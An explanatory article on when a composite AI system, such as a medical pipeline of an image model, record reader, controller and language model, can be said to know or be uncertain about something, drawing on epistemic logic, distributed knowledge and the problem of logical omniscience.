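# What a system made of several AI models knows, and what it is uncertain about

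## The question and the terms it needs

A composite AI system consists of two or more models or programs that exchange results and produce a joint output. Its components can differ in what they hold true and how sure they are, so it is unclear when we can say that the system as a whole knows something or is uncertain. This question belongs to both computer science and epistemology, the philosophical theory of knowledge.

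Suppose a medical system has four components. An image model detects whether a scan shows a shadow (statement *s*). A record reader detects from the patient's file whether the patient has an old scar at that place (statement *r*). A language model, which is a program trained to predict and produce text, writes the report for the doctor. A controller decides what happens to the outputs of the other three. In this example, the shadow is always harmless if both *s* and *r* are true.

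Suppose first that both detectors are reliable, and that *s* and *r* are both true for a certain patient. The image model has found the shadow in the scan and the record reader has found the scar in the file, but neither has access to the other's source. Together, the two findings are enough to conclude that the shadow is harmless. Does the system know that it is harmless? The answer may seem to depend on whether the controller has combined the findings yet, or on whether it would do so if a doctor asked.

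In the second variant, the image model gives *s* a probability of only 0.85, and the controller records anything above 0.80 as fact. The figures follow a case in *Can machines be uncertain?* (Rosa, 2026) that involves a neural network and a threshold. The controller stores *s* in the system's memory without its probability, and the language model then writes in the report, without qualification, that the scan shows a shadow. Is the system uncertain whether there is a shadow, given that the image model's output leaves a 15% chance that there is none?

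### Forms of composite system

Engineers usually speak of "compound AI systems", a term that first appeared in a post from Berkeley's AI research group. AIhub reprinted the post as *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024). *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) represents such a system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* is the set of other components, and *D* is the design that fixes how they interact. The design matters here as much as the parts do, because two systems with the same *L* and *C* can differ in whether one component's finding reaches another.

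A pipeline passes results from one component to the next in a set order. The medical system is roughly a pipeline, and so is the office assistant that *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses as its illustration. The assistant fetches clauses of a firm's procurement policy, drafts an answer from them, sends the draft to a verifier, and then either returns the answer or passes it to a human reviewer. Early errors can grow in a pipeline because later steps use an intermediate result as if it were certain, even when the evidence for it was weak.

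An ensemble instead puts one question to several models, or to one model many times, and merges the answers. When Google launched Gemini, it measured the model's score on a standard benchmark with a method that calls the model 32 times, and AIhub notes that this raised doubts about the comparison with a single call to GPT-4. The members of an ensemble all address the same proposition, unlike the image model and the record reader, which always address different ones.

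Agents are language models that plan, call tools, look at the results and repeat the process. Several agents can divide a task and discuss it, and Chen and colleagues describe the emerging protocols for their messages. One agent's findings can help another only if they reach it through a message or shared memory.

Many systems consist of a language model and a source that it can consult. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) lists web search among the additions to a language model, along with simulators and code interpreters. Another addition is a store of documents, which the model uses in retrieval-augmented generation. The system cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its content. It turns the user's question into a vector too, picks the chunks whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction, and adds them to the question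 as input for the language model. The model therefore answers any given question without receiving most of the store. Few people would say that a model with a search tool knows everything on the web. They may be less sure whether a system knows a hospital's own guidelines when it stores them internally and fetches them on demand, though the mechanism is much the same.

### Knowledge, belief and credence

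What one knows or believes is a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence states. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) summarises the most common philosophical account, on which a belief is an attitude towards the truth of a proposition. Representationalists look for an internal state that carries the content of the belief, while dispositionalists define the belief by how its owner behaves. Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) offers a test that draws on both views. A belief serves as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and guides action, whereas a working hypothesis is used only to decide what to check next. Producing a sentence is not enough to pass this test. A language model may produce a conclusion under one prompt and, under another, a denial that its analysis justifies the conclusion, and neither sentence has to express a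 belief.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A number that a model outputs may not be a credence. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) reports an argument by Keeling and Street that all three usual ways of measuring a language model's confidence are unreliable. If we ask the model for a figure, the randomness of text generation affects the reply. If we count how often repeated runs agree, the count depends on settings that the user controls. And the probability of the next piece of text is not the probability that a proposition is true. The image model is an easier case because one of its outputs can stand for *s* alone, and we can assume for this example that 0.85 is its credence.

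Knowledge requires truth, so nobody can know that there is a scar if there is none. Most accounts also require belief and a further condition that rules out lucky guesses. Philosophers have long disagreed about what that condition should be. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions from the philosophical literature, restated each as a condition on a language model, and surveyed people about them. Of the 105 people who answered, about half called themselves philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists.

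| A language model knows *p* if and only if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is true, and the model believes *p*, believes whatever follows from *p*, and believes nothing that implies the contrary | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| *p* is true, and the model believes *p* with a justification that people can at least partly inspect | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
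| the model has *p* in its store of knowledge (knowledge is basic, and no analysis into belief and other parts is possible) | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| *p* is true, and the model believes *p* from a cause that aims only at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| the model believes *p*, and the belief helps it to make correct and relevant predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

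The questionnaire left out the top-row definition's requirement about logical consequences, which may have reduced that definition's support among the philosophers. The choice of definition can change whether a model counts as knowing something. Fierro and colleagues questioned the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not. Because these answers contradict each other, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals under the demanding true-belief definition. It does know this under the justification definition, because it could explain the classification step by step, and under the prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right most of the time.

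Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not know anything at present and 11% said that they do. Of the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether such models could know something in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The sample was small, and the responses date from 2024, so the answers about "at present" concern the models of that year.

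All five definitions are about a single language model. Fierro and colleagues come closest to a composite system when they discuss work by Kassner and colleagues, who gave a language model a "belief bank", an extra component that makes its stated beliefs more consistent. If anything knows more as a result, it seems to be the model and the belief bank together. But none of the definitions has a rule for the case where one component holds *s*, another holds *r*, and a conclusion follows only from both.

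A sceptic may deny that AI systems have beliefs at all. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives the main ground for this, which is that a system's outputs may not reflect any stable internal state that plays the part of a belief. It also replies that training only to reduce a measure of error could still produce such states as a by-product, so whether a given system has them is largely an empirical matter. Rosa sets consciousness aside and asks only what role a state would have to play, or what behaviour would have to go with it, for the system to count as uncertain. Without some such step, we would have to settle whether machines have minds before we could take up the question about composite systems.

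### Epistemic and subjective uncertainty

Rosa distinguishes epistemic from subjective uncertainty. A system's uncertainty is epistemic if its information leaves a question open, and subjective if the system itself treats the question as open, whatever its information supports. A man who is completely sure that intelligent aliens live on some distant planet, although his total evidence does not settle the question, has only epistemic uncertainty. A woman who doubts that she can learn Italian, despite conclusive evidence that she can, has only subjective uncertainty.

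The medical system can resemble either of them. It resembles the believer in aliens when the controller turns 0.85 into a recorded fact, because its information leaves *s* open while *s* is closed in its memory. Unlike the man, who has no doubting part, the system still contains an image model whose output is 0.85. A case like this, in which a component seems uncertain while the whole acts as if it were certain, is a level split. The system resembles the woman who doubts her Italian when its detectors are reliable but the controller has not combined the findings. Its information then settles that the shadow is harmless, but the report may still ask a doctor to look into it. This holds only if findings scattered over several components count as the system's information, which is one of the points in dispute.

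A system can lack an answer without being uncertain. Rosa points out that a network that sorts animals into mammals and non-mammals is not uncertain about where you are, because nobody designed it to address that question. By the same reasoning, the record reader is not uncertain about whether the scan shows a shadow.

Machine-learning researchers use the word "epistemic" differently, which causes confusion. They distinguish data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from the training material, as when the people who label product reviews disagree on whether "Thanks a lot" is sincere or sarcastic. Model uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, as when it has seen too few examples and classes some bears as mammals but not others. Many of these researchers call model uncertainty "epistemic", and Rosa observes in a footnote that they mean roughly what he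 means by "subjective". Calling it "model uncertainty" avoids the confusion and leaves "epistemic" for questions that a system's information does not settle.

### Why it matters whose knowledge it is

One reason is that people's trust in others depends partly on what they think those others know. Fierro and colleagues point out that we tend to lose trust in people who seem not to know basic facts. In a composite system, it is unclear where that trust should go. The doctor, for example, reads a report from the language model, which has never processed the scan.

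Overconfidence is another. Rosa wants AI systems to be uncertain exactly when they should be, and neural networks are well known to be more confident than their evidence allows. But we can't call a composite system overconfident without knowing what its confidence is, and the image model's 0.85 and the controller's entry imply different levels of confidence. Xia and colleagues approach this difficulty from the engineering side. Their notation labels every uncertainty signal with the actor whose uncertainty it expresses, which need not be the component that computed the signal or the one that acts on it. The uncertainty is still the language model's when the office assistant uses that model's confidence in a draft to decide on the next step, but it is the system's when the assistant warns a member of staff that its policy coverage looks incomplete.

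Attribution also matters when researchers try to find out what a system has learned. They often test a language model's knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences, but Fierro and colleagues note that a model may put Berlin into one sentence about the capital of Germany and Hamburg into another that means the same. To decide whether that model has learned the fact, researchers need an account of what knowing it consists in. For a composite system, they must also decide which components to test.

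Some practical questions can be answered without settling attribution. Agolli discusses an agent that keeps a conclusion despite rejecting it in its own self-assessment, and allows that the two conflicting states may be outputs of two processes rather than attitudes of one agent. Attribution determines whether the conflict is a form of irrationality in a single agent or a disagreement between its components. In either case, the advice to designers is that a rule that always favors the self-assessment can discard sound conclusions.

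There are four accounts of when a whole system knows something or is uncertain about it. In possible-worlds logic, a system knows whatever is true in every possible world, or complete way things could be, that its stored state does not rule out. Distributed knowledge is defined in the same way, using what the states of several components rule out together. On the functional account, a state counts as uncertainty only if it has the effects in the system that uncertainty should have. Interpretationists ascribe whatever knowledge and uncertainty make the best sense of the system's behaviour, or of its physical state. The group account treats the components as members of something like a committee or a research team, and concerns the conditions under which such a group knows something that perhaps no member knows alone.

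## Knowledge as what the system's state rules out

Possible-worlds logic starts from the idea that information excludes alternatives. A doctor who learns that a scan shows a shadow can rule out every possibility in which it shows none. She knows whatever is true in all the possibilities that remain. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built a logic of knowledge on this idea in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the book has been the field's foundational text ever since.

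Logicians usually work with Kripke models, which bear the name of the logician Saul Kripke. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, a record of which basic statements are true in each world, and a relation for each agent. The relation for agent *i* links a world *w* to all the worlds that *i*'s information in *w* leaves open. If φ stands for any statement and *K*ᵢφ for "*i* knows φ", then the truth clause, as van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) give it in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, amounts to this:

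*K*ᵢφ is true in *w* if and only if φ is true in every world to which *i*'s relation links *w*.

If φ is true in some of these worlds and false in others, *i* does not know whether φ is true. This is the formal counterpart of epistemic uncertainty.

Computer scientists mostly assume that the relation links two worlds exactly when the agent cannot tell them apart. Every world is then linked to itself, the links run in both directions, and two links in a row always amount to one. Mathematicians call this an equivalence relation. It sorts the worlds into separate cells, and an agent knows what is true throughout the cell that contains the actual world. Knowledge then obeys the principles of a logic called S5:

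- Truth: if *i* knows φ, then φ is true.
- Closure: if *i* knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then *i* knows ψ.
- Positive introspection: if *i* knows φ, then *i* knows that it knows φ.
- Negative introspection: if *i* does not know φ, then *i* knows that it does not know φ.

The principle of truth is hardly controversial, but closure is, because it contributes to logical omniscience, which no real reasoner has. Hintikka rejected negative introspection. He counted a world as an alternative for an agent only if the agent knows at least as much there as it does now. A world in which you have learned something more is then an alternative to your present one, but not the reverse, so the links do not always run in both directions. His objection has force if knowledge is a commitment that the knower makes, but much less if "knowledge" describes the information in a machine's state, which is how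 computer scientists came to use the word.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

The computer scientists Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi replaced the unexplained links between worlds with facts about machines. In their framework, a run is one complete history that a system could have. At every moment of a run, the system has a global state, made up of a local state for each component and a state of the environment. The environment's state covers everything else that matters, such as whether the patient has a scar. A point is a run together with a moment in it. Component *i* knows φ at a point if and only if φ is true at every point, in any run, where *i* has the same local state. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (2024) applies this definition to vehicles that have to share a crossing.

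Fagin and his colleagues call such a set of runs, together with its assignment of truth values, an interpreted system. It is also a Kripke model whose worlds are the points. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the model's relations are always equivalence relations, because they connect points at which an agent has the same local state. The introspection principles therefore hold. Suppose the record reader does not know that the shadow is harmless. Then there is a point at which it has the same local state and the shadow is not harmless. That point remains an alternative at every point where the record reader is in this state, so it lacks the knowledge at all of them. It therefore "knows that it does not know", although no part of the program examines any other part.

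The definition also makes precise the assumption that the image model is reliable. The image model knows *s* if it never enters the state "shadow found" when there is no shadow. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* points out that we cannot evaluate a test for knowledge until we know the other possible runs of the system. If the hospital buys a scanner that sometimes produces a smudge, and the image model mistakes the smudge for a shadow, there are new points at which the model is in the state "shadow found" and *s* is false. The model then no longer knows *s*, even for a patient who has a shadow and even though nothing inside the model has changed.

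A programmer's label for a state does not determine what the state carries information about. In one variant, the controller records *s* as a fact after an output of 0.85. If scans without a shadow sometimes receive that output, the image model does not know *s*. The controller does not know it either, because its entry "*s*" only rules out the points at which the output was 0.80 or lower. The controller has less information than the image model, since its entry would have been the same after an output of 0.99. On this account, the system remains epistemically uncertain whether there is a shadow, even if the controller has recorded *s* and the report sounds confident.

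All this assumes that the image model keeps its output and discards the scan. If its local state still contained the scan, any two points with the same local state would have the same scan, so they would agree on whether it shows a shadow. The image model would then know *s* whatever its output, even 0.10. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) leaves the details of the local state to the application, and in this example those details determine whether the image model knows *s*.

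The person describing the system ascribes this kind of knowledge to it. The system needs neither consciousness nor an inner sentence that means *s*. John McCarthy had already defended such ascriptions in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair it. He was willing to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats, and he left open whether what a machine believes is a sentence or something more abstract.

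McCarthy argued that talk of belief is useful even when we have the complete program, because we usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment, and simulating the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. A fault may also be easier to find if we first diagnose a false belief and then look for the code that produced it. He acknowledged that these reasons are about our own limitations, but they apply at least as strongly to a system of several large models.

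Stanley Rosenschein extended the idea in the 1980s with situated automata theory, which he developed for robots. A machine in a certain state carries the information that φ if φ is true in its environment whenever the machine is in that state. A designer can prove that a simple circuit carries such information even if the circuit stores no formulas and draws no inferences. People reason about the machine's knowledge when they design or analyse it, and the machine itself only has to be in the right states at the right times.

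Engineers reason this way even without the logic. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) cites a typical argument about networks, that once the sender has received the acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived, so it can discard its copy and send the next one. The argument is sound if an acknowledgement never arrives without a delivery, which is exactly the condition that the definition in terms of local states expresses. The main attraction of the possible-worlds account for composite systems is that it lets one use a description of the system to prove or refute a claim about what a component knows.

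### What several components know together

Saying that a group knows φ can mean several things. It can mean that every member knows φ. It can also mean that φ is common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Or it can mean that φ is distributed knowledge, which requires that φ is true in every world that no member can rule out. Halpern and Moses describe distributed knowledge as what someone would know if they knew everything that each member knows.

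Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define all three kinds of group knowledge by the same truth clause and vary only the relation. For "everyone knows", the relation links two worlds if at least one member's relation does. For common knowledge, it links *w* to any world reachable from *w* by a chain of such links of any length. For distributed knowledge, it links two worlds only if every member's relation does. Fewer links leave fewer alternatives and so allow more knowledge, which is why distributed knowledge is the easiest of the three to have and common knowledge the hardest.

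Messages alone may never produce common knowledge. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Ann emails Bob about a dinner and Bob reads the message. Both now know about the dinner, but Ann does not know that Bob knows. If he replies and she reads the reply, she knows that he knows, but he does not know that she has read it. Components that exchange messages have the same problem, and Halpern and Moses prove that they cannot attain common knowledge if communication is not guaranteed. Common knowledge would therefore be a strange condition to place on the knowledge of a whole system. Requiring that "everyone knows" is also too demanding, since the image model would have to know about the scar before the system could.

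Distributed knowledge fits the medical system better. A small model has four worlds, which differ in whether there is a shadow (*s*) and whether there is a scar (*r*). The statement *h* is that there is a harmless shadow. To keep the model small, we assume a shadow without a scar is never harmless, so *h* is true only where *s* and *r* are both true. The actual world is (*s*, *r*), both detectors are reliable, and neither has received anything from the other.

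| World | *h* | Image model | Record reader | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, *r* | true | open | open | open |
| *s*, not *r* | false | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| not *s*, *r* | false | ruled out | open | ruled out |
| not *s*, not *r* | false | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

The image model cannot distinguish (*s*, *r*) from (*s*, not *r*), where *h* is false, so it does not know *h*. The record reader cannot distinguish (*s*, *r*) from (not *s*, *r*), where *h* is also false, so it does not know *h* either. Only (*s*, *r*) is possible for both components, and *h* is true there. The two components therefore have distributed knowledge that the shadow is harmless.

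Distributed knowledge can include statements that no single member knows. In the example, the image model knows *s*, and it also knows that the shadow is harmless if there is a scar, because this conditional is true in both of the worlds that the model leaves open. The record reader knows *r*. No component knows *h*, which follows only when we combine a premise from each. For this reason van Ditmarsch and colleagues reject the definition of distributed knowledge as what at least one member knows. Their definition compares sets of worlds instead of statements. Two formal models of a system can agree on everything that each member knows and still differ in what is distributed knowledge, so the members could not always discover it by exchanging statements.

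### The joint state of the components

So far we have treated the detectors as a group of two knowers. We can also treat the composite system as a single knower with a local state of its own. The obvious candidate for that state is the list of its components' local states. Write ℓᵢ(*x*) for the local state of component *i* at point *x*, and suppose that there are *n* components. What the system knows then follows from the definitions already given:

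1. The system's local state at *x* is the list ⟨ℓ₁(*x*), …, ℓₙ(*x*)⟩.
2. Two lists are the same if and only if they agree in every place. So the system has the same local state at *x* and *y* if and only if ℓᵢ(*x*) = ℓᵢ(*y*) for every component *i*.
3. The system therefore cannot tell *x* from *y* if and only if none of its components can. Its indistinguishability relation is the intersection of theirs, which means that it contains just those pairs of points that belong to all of them.
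4. By the truth clause, the system knows φ at *x* if and only if φ is true at every point that no component can tell from *x*. But this is the condition for φ to be distributed knowledge among the components.

A system whose state is the list of its components' states thus knows exactly what its components have distributed knowledge of. This holds for pipelines, ensembles and agents with any number of components, whether or not the components exchange messages. In the medical example, the system knows that the shadow is harmless as soon as both detectors have their findings, even if the controller never reads either finding.

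The only part of the proof open to much dispute is its first line, which defines the system's local state. Adding a component can never take away knowledge in this sense, because a longer list distinguishes at least as many points. If the system includes a store of the hospital's guidelines, and the store is always up to date, then the system knows all the guidelines, including those it has never fetched for any question. McCarthy went some way in this direction when he suggested that a program for planning trips might have to ascribe "a passive form of knowledge" to books. The web, however, belongs to the environment of a model that can search it, so the model with its search tool does not know everything on the web. The two cases differ only because we have already decided that the store is part of the system and the web is not.

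### Where the system's boundary lies

Someone who finds the result too generous can choose a different local state for the system. The controller decides what happens to the findings, so its state might be the right one. Or we could take the state of the language model, which writes the only text that the doctor reads. Suppose that the controller tells the language model to report a harmless shadow only when it has received both findings. Whether the system knows *h* then depends on the boundary and on how far the findings have travelled:

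| Stage | Joint state | Controller's state | Language model's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors have their findings and have sent nothing | knows *h* | does not know *h* | does not know *h* |
| The image model's finding has reached the controller | knows *h* | does not know *h* | does not know *h* |
| Both findings have reached the controller | knows *h* | knows *h* | does not know *h* |
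| The language model has received the instruction | knows *h* | knows *h* | knows *h* |

In the third row, the controller knows *h* once both findings are in its memory, even if it has not yet drawn the conclusion. This is logical omniscience again, although the narrower boundary at least requires the information to reach the controller's memory.

Information can arrive without a message. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe two mothers whose daughters may each be at the playground or the library. Each girl must call her mother if she is at the playground without the other, so a mother who gets no call knows that her daughter is not there alone. In the same way, if the record reader sends a message within one second when it finds no scar, and sends nothing when it finds one, then after a second of silence the controller knows *r*. Searching the controller's memory for an entry about a scar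 would be a poor way to find out what it knows, because the information lies in the absence of an entry and the rules that all the components follow.

We can reasonably treat the controller's state as the system's state if we are interested in what the system does. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a local state should consist of the information the agent may use in deciding how to act. The medical system acts through its controller. If the record reader's finding has not reached the controller, the finding cannot influence whether the report asks the doctor to look into the shadow. Someone who said the system knew *h* at that stage, and expected it to act on that knowledge, would predict the wrong report.

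The same rule can favour the joint state in a system of a different design. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* assumes that a local state holds all the information to which the agent has access. If the controller can query every component at any time and does so before each decision, it is reasonable to say that the system has access to all their states. A shared memory makes the case stronger. Halpern and Moses consider processors whose knowledge depends only on the contents of a shared memory. These processors all know the same things, so their distributed, individual and common knowledge are the same. For such a system, it hardly matters where we draw the boundary. Many composite systems have a shared memory but don't meet this condition, because each model receives only the part of the memory selected for it.

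The joint state also helps engineers repair the system. Suppose the report recommends a follow-up on a shadow that was harmless. An engineer who looks only at the controller's state can see that the controller did not know about the scar, but she can't tell whether the record reader had missed it. She can see from the joint state that the record reader had found the scar, so the fault lies in the connection. McCarthy's test of usefulness therefore supports using the controller's state to predict the report and the joint state to find out what went wrong.

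Halpern and Moses need both notions to describe a common task in computing. In a deadlock, processes on several machines all wait for one another, and none can continue. Each machine has information only about its own processes, so the existence of the deadlock is at first only distributed knowledge. Programmers write detection algorithms to turn it into knowledge that a particular machine has, a change Halpern and Moses call "fact discovery". The machines together must already have the information for these algorithms to succeed, but the algorithms would achieve nothing if distributed knowledge were already knowledge in every sense that matters.

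The argument for using the language model's state is that the doctor has only the report to rely on, and she may want to know whether the component that wrote it had the information to support it. But applying this boundary to the system as a whole has an odd result. If a controller had received both findings and cancelled the follow-up, it would have acted correctly on its information, yet we would still have to say the system did not know the shadow was harmless, because the language model never received that information.

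Possible-worlds logic works equally well with any local state, so we have to choose between these boundaries based on what we want to explain. Once we have fixed the boundary and the set of possible runs, what the system knows is still a matter of fact. Many apparent disagreements about whether a composite system knows something may be disagreements about which state is meant. It remains open whether one boundary is right for the ordinary question of what the system knows, and the logic alone gives no reason to think so.

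### Epistemic ensembles

The models described so far represent what components know at a point, but they are awkward for specifying how components should behave. Epistemic ensembles are a current formalism for this purpose. *Epistemic ensembles in semantic, symbolic, and distributed environments* (Knapp, Hennicker and Wirsing, 2026) defines an ensemble as a family of agents that run at the same time, each with its own process. A process consists of actions that pass knowledge on and statements about knowledge that set the conditions for performing them.

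Their running example has two agents. Agent 1 knows whether a bit, *x*, is true, and agent 2 does not. Agent 1 keeps sending the value, over a channel that may lose messages, until it knows that agent 2 knows the value. Once agent 2 has learned the value, it sends an acknowledgement, which always arrives.

Suppose that *x* is true. The initial model has two worlds, one where *x* is true and one where it is false, and agent 2 cannot tell them apart. When agent 1 sends its message, the formalism pairs each world with each event that could have happened there. The message can get through only where *x* is true, while it is always possible that nothing arrives. This gives three new worlds:

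- *x* is true and the message has arrived.
- *x* is true and nothing has arrived.
- *x* is false and nothing has arrived.

If the message does arrive, agent 2 can rule out the other two worlds and knows *x*. Agent 1 cannot tell the first world from the second, so it does not know that agent 2 knows *x*, and it sends the message again. The acknowledgement removes this uncertainty, and agent 1 stops sending.

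Models of this kind grow quickly because every action can multiply the number of worlds. In the example, repeated sending produces an infinite series of different models. Knapp and colleagues therefore also represent the situation by a finite list of statements about who knows what, which they update after each action. Six statements are enough for the two agents, and the possible histories then form a finite diagram. *Epistemic Ensembles in Semantic and Symbolic Environments* (Hennicker, Knapp and Wirsing, 2024) had already related these two representations. The 2026 paper adds a third version, in which each agent has its own knowledge base and there is no central record. Its main theorem is that the three versions can simulate one another step by step and satisfy the same statements about the ensemble's behaviour, provided that they start from matching states and that the chosen statements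 are rich enough to describe the effects of the actions. A designer can thus use possible worlds to reason about an ensemble and then build it from separate programs that store no worlds.

In the medical system, the image model's process is to tell the controller *s* if it knows *s*, and the record reader's is to tell the controller *r* if it knows *r*. If the controller knows *h*, it instructs the language model to report a harmless shadow; otherwise, it instructs the language model to ask for a follow-up. Every condition in an agent's process must concern what that agent itself knows, so that the agent can decide it alone. Even "agent 1 knows *x* or agent 2 knows *x*" is not allowed, because neither agent can check it. The language used by Knapp and colleagues has no operator for distributed knowledge, so no process can wait until the detectors jointly know *h*. For the system to act on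 what its components know only jointly, the designer has to write the steps that combine their findings.

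## Where possible-worlds models idealise too much, and the repairs

The possible-worlds definition of knowledge does not mention reasoning, so an agent knows everything that a perfect reasoner could work out from the same information. Logicians call this property logical omniscience. It follows directly from the truth clause:

- If φ implies ψ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is true. So if φ is true in all the worlds that an agent leaves open, ψ is true in all of them too. The agent knows every consequence of what it knows.
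- A logical truth is true in every world, and therefore in all the worlds that an agent leaves open. Every agent knows every logical truth, whatever state it is in.
- Two equivalent statements are true in exactly the same worlds. No agent can know one without knowing the other.

Nobody reasons as well as these models assume. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives some everyday examples: we say we don't know the twelfth digit of pi, we complain about our change when we have miscounted it, and we make stupid moves in chess. Replacing knowledge with credence does not help, because the standard axioms of probability require every logical truth to have a credence of 1 and logically equivalent statements to have the same credence.

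### A proposer and a checker

Suppose that one component proposes 17 and 23 as factors of 391, and another multiplies them and confirms the result. It seems obvious that the system has found something out, but the possible-worlds definition can't represent the discovery. 17 × 23 equals 391 in every possible world, including all those that either component leaves open, so by this definition each component knew it before they exchanged anything. Intersecting their sets of worlds therefore adds no arithmetical knowledge, though the components may learn something about each other, such as that the proposer has output 17 and 23.

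Anyone can factor 391 by hand, but for a number with several hundred digits, the definition implies that the checker already knows factors that nobody may be able to find in practice. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* mentions security as a field where this matters, because an analyst there wants to describe an adversary who cannot factor a large number, and a logically omniscient adversary would already know the factors.

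Engineers often add a component only for its reasoning. The office assistant described earlier, for example, sends each draft answer to a verifier before it replies. In a possible-worlds model, if the right answer follows from the policy clauses the assistant has fetched, the language model knows the answer as soon as it receives them, and a verifier that only rereads them can add no knowledge. The logic therefore can't describe why anyone would want such a verifier.

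Assuming logical omniscience also distorts decisions about which component to call. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has left the answer on a note, which Watson can read with very little effort. On the usual Bayesian theory, a rational agent maximises expected utility and is certain of every logical truth, including the solution. Reading the note would then take effort and gain Watson nothing, so he ought not to read it. By the same reasoning, a controller should never spend resources on calling the checker.

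### Components that contradict each other

A different problem arises when components' beliefs may be false. Suppose the patient's file contains an outdated note that the scan is clear. The record reader then believes there is no shadow, while the image model believes there is one. The truth clause for knowledge also works for belief if we drop the requirement that an agent leave the actual world open. The image model leaves open only worlds with a shadow, and the record reader only worlds without one.

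No world belongs to both sets. If distributed belief covers whatever is true in every world that neither component rules out, this pair has distributed belief in everything, because no world is left in which a statement could be false. Halpern and Pucella point out that an agent who considers no world possible "knows" even a contradiction. The pair has distributed belief that the shadow is harmless, that it is not harmless, and that 391 is prime, although each component's own beliefs are consistent.

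Distributed knowledge cannot collapse in this way, because nobody can know something false, so the actual world is always in the intersection. But a controller that stores *s* as a fact after an output of 0.85 will sometimes store a falsehood, which may contradict something that another component holds. If ten components agree about everything and an eleventh contradicts them about just one scan, all eleven together have distributed belief in every statement. Distributed belief is therefore useless for an ensemble, whose members can be expected to disagree.

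### What a network knows about its own ignorance

S5 includes negative introspection, which means that an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) defends an external notion of machine knowledge that obeys S5, and shows that the properties of this knowledge depend in subtle ways on what we assume about the system.

Negative introspection is easy to misread when applied to a trained network. Once the hospital has the scanner whose smudges look like shadows, the image model no longer knows *s*, and the principle implies that it knows that it does not. But this new "knowledge" cannot affect the model's output, so the controller receives no warning.

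A programmer can give a component a special state for missing information and make sure it enters that state at the right times. Training may not produce such a state. A language model that invents a reference does not know that the reference exists, but it may output the reference as fluently as a real one. We have to test a given network to find out whether it can signal its own ignorance, and its satisfying S5 is no evidence either way.

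### Awareness and grasping

In 1988, Fagin and Halpern proposed distinguishing implicit from explicit knowledge. Implicit knowledge is knowledge as the usual truth clause defines it. An agent explicitly knows φ if it implicitly knows φ and is also aware of φ. For every world, the model lists the statements the agent is aware of, and the modeller can choose any set of statements for this list.

The effect of this depends on what "aware" means. It may mean that the agent has the concepts in the statement. Halpern and Pucella note that economists mostly use this sense, in which an agent is unaware of certain basic statements and of every compound statement that contains any of them. This suits the image model, which has no concept of a scar. It can also relax another idealisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Standard models fix the basic statements at the outset,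 so they cannot represent an agent that acquires a new one.

But an agent can have the concepts and still not know the result. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) examines a consequence of Fagin and Halpern's definition. If an agent implicitly knows φ and that φ implies ψ, then it explicitly knows ψ as soon as it is aware of ψ. Under this definition, a controller with *s* and *r* in memory explicitly knows that the shadow is harmless as soon as a doctor asks whether it is, provided that understanding the question makes the controller aware of the statement. Likewise, a checker that understands "17 × 23 = 391" explicitly knows it before doing any multiplication. The paper refines the definition of explicit knowledge, using a more expressive logic.

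We could instead say that an agent becomes aware of a statement only when it has worked out whether the statement is true. The checker then gains explicit knowledge by multiplying, as it should. But the list of statements the agent is aware of now only records which computations have succeeded, and we would have to know that already to write the list. This can still be reasonable. Halpern and Pucella describe a woman who wonders whether an eavesdropper has decrypted a message and does not care how. She can use a model in which the eavesdropper is aware of the message's content in some worlds and not in others.

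When components contradict each other, awareness limits the damage but does not remove it. If the image model and the record reader are together aware of every statement about shadows and scars, they explicitly believe all of these statements and their negations, but not that 391 is prime. We could also require at least one world to remain open, but Halpern and Pucella prove that an agent's explicit beliefs must then be consistent with one another, so the model cannot represent the conflict at all. Awareness also leaves credences unchanged. Equivalent statements keep the same probability, and the checker's credence in 17 × 23 = 391 is 1 before it multiplies.

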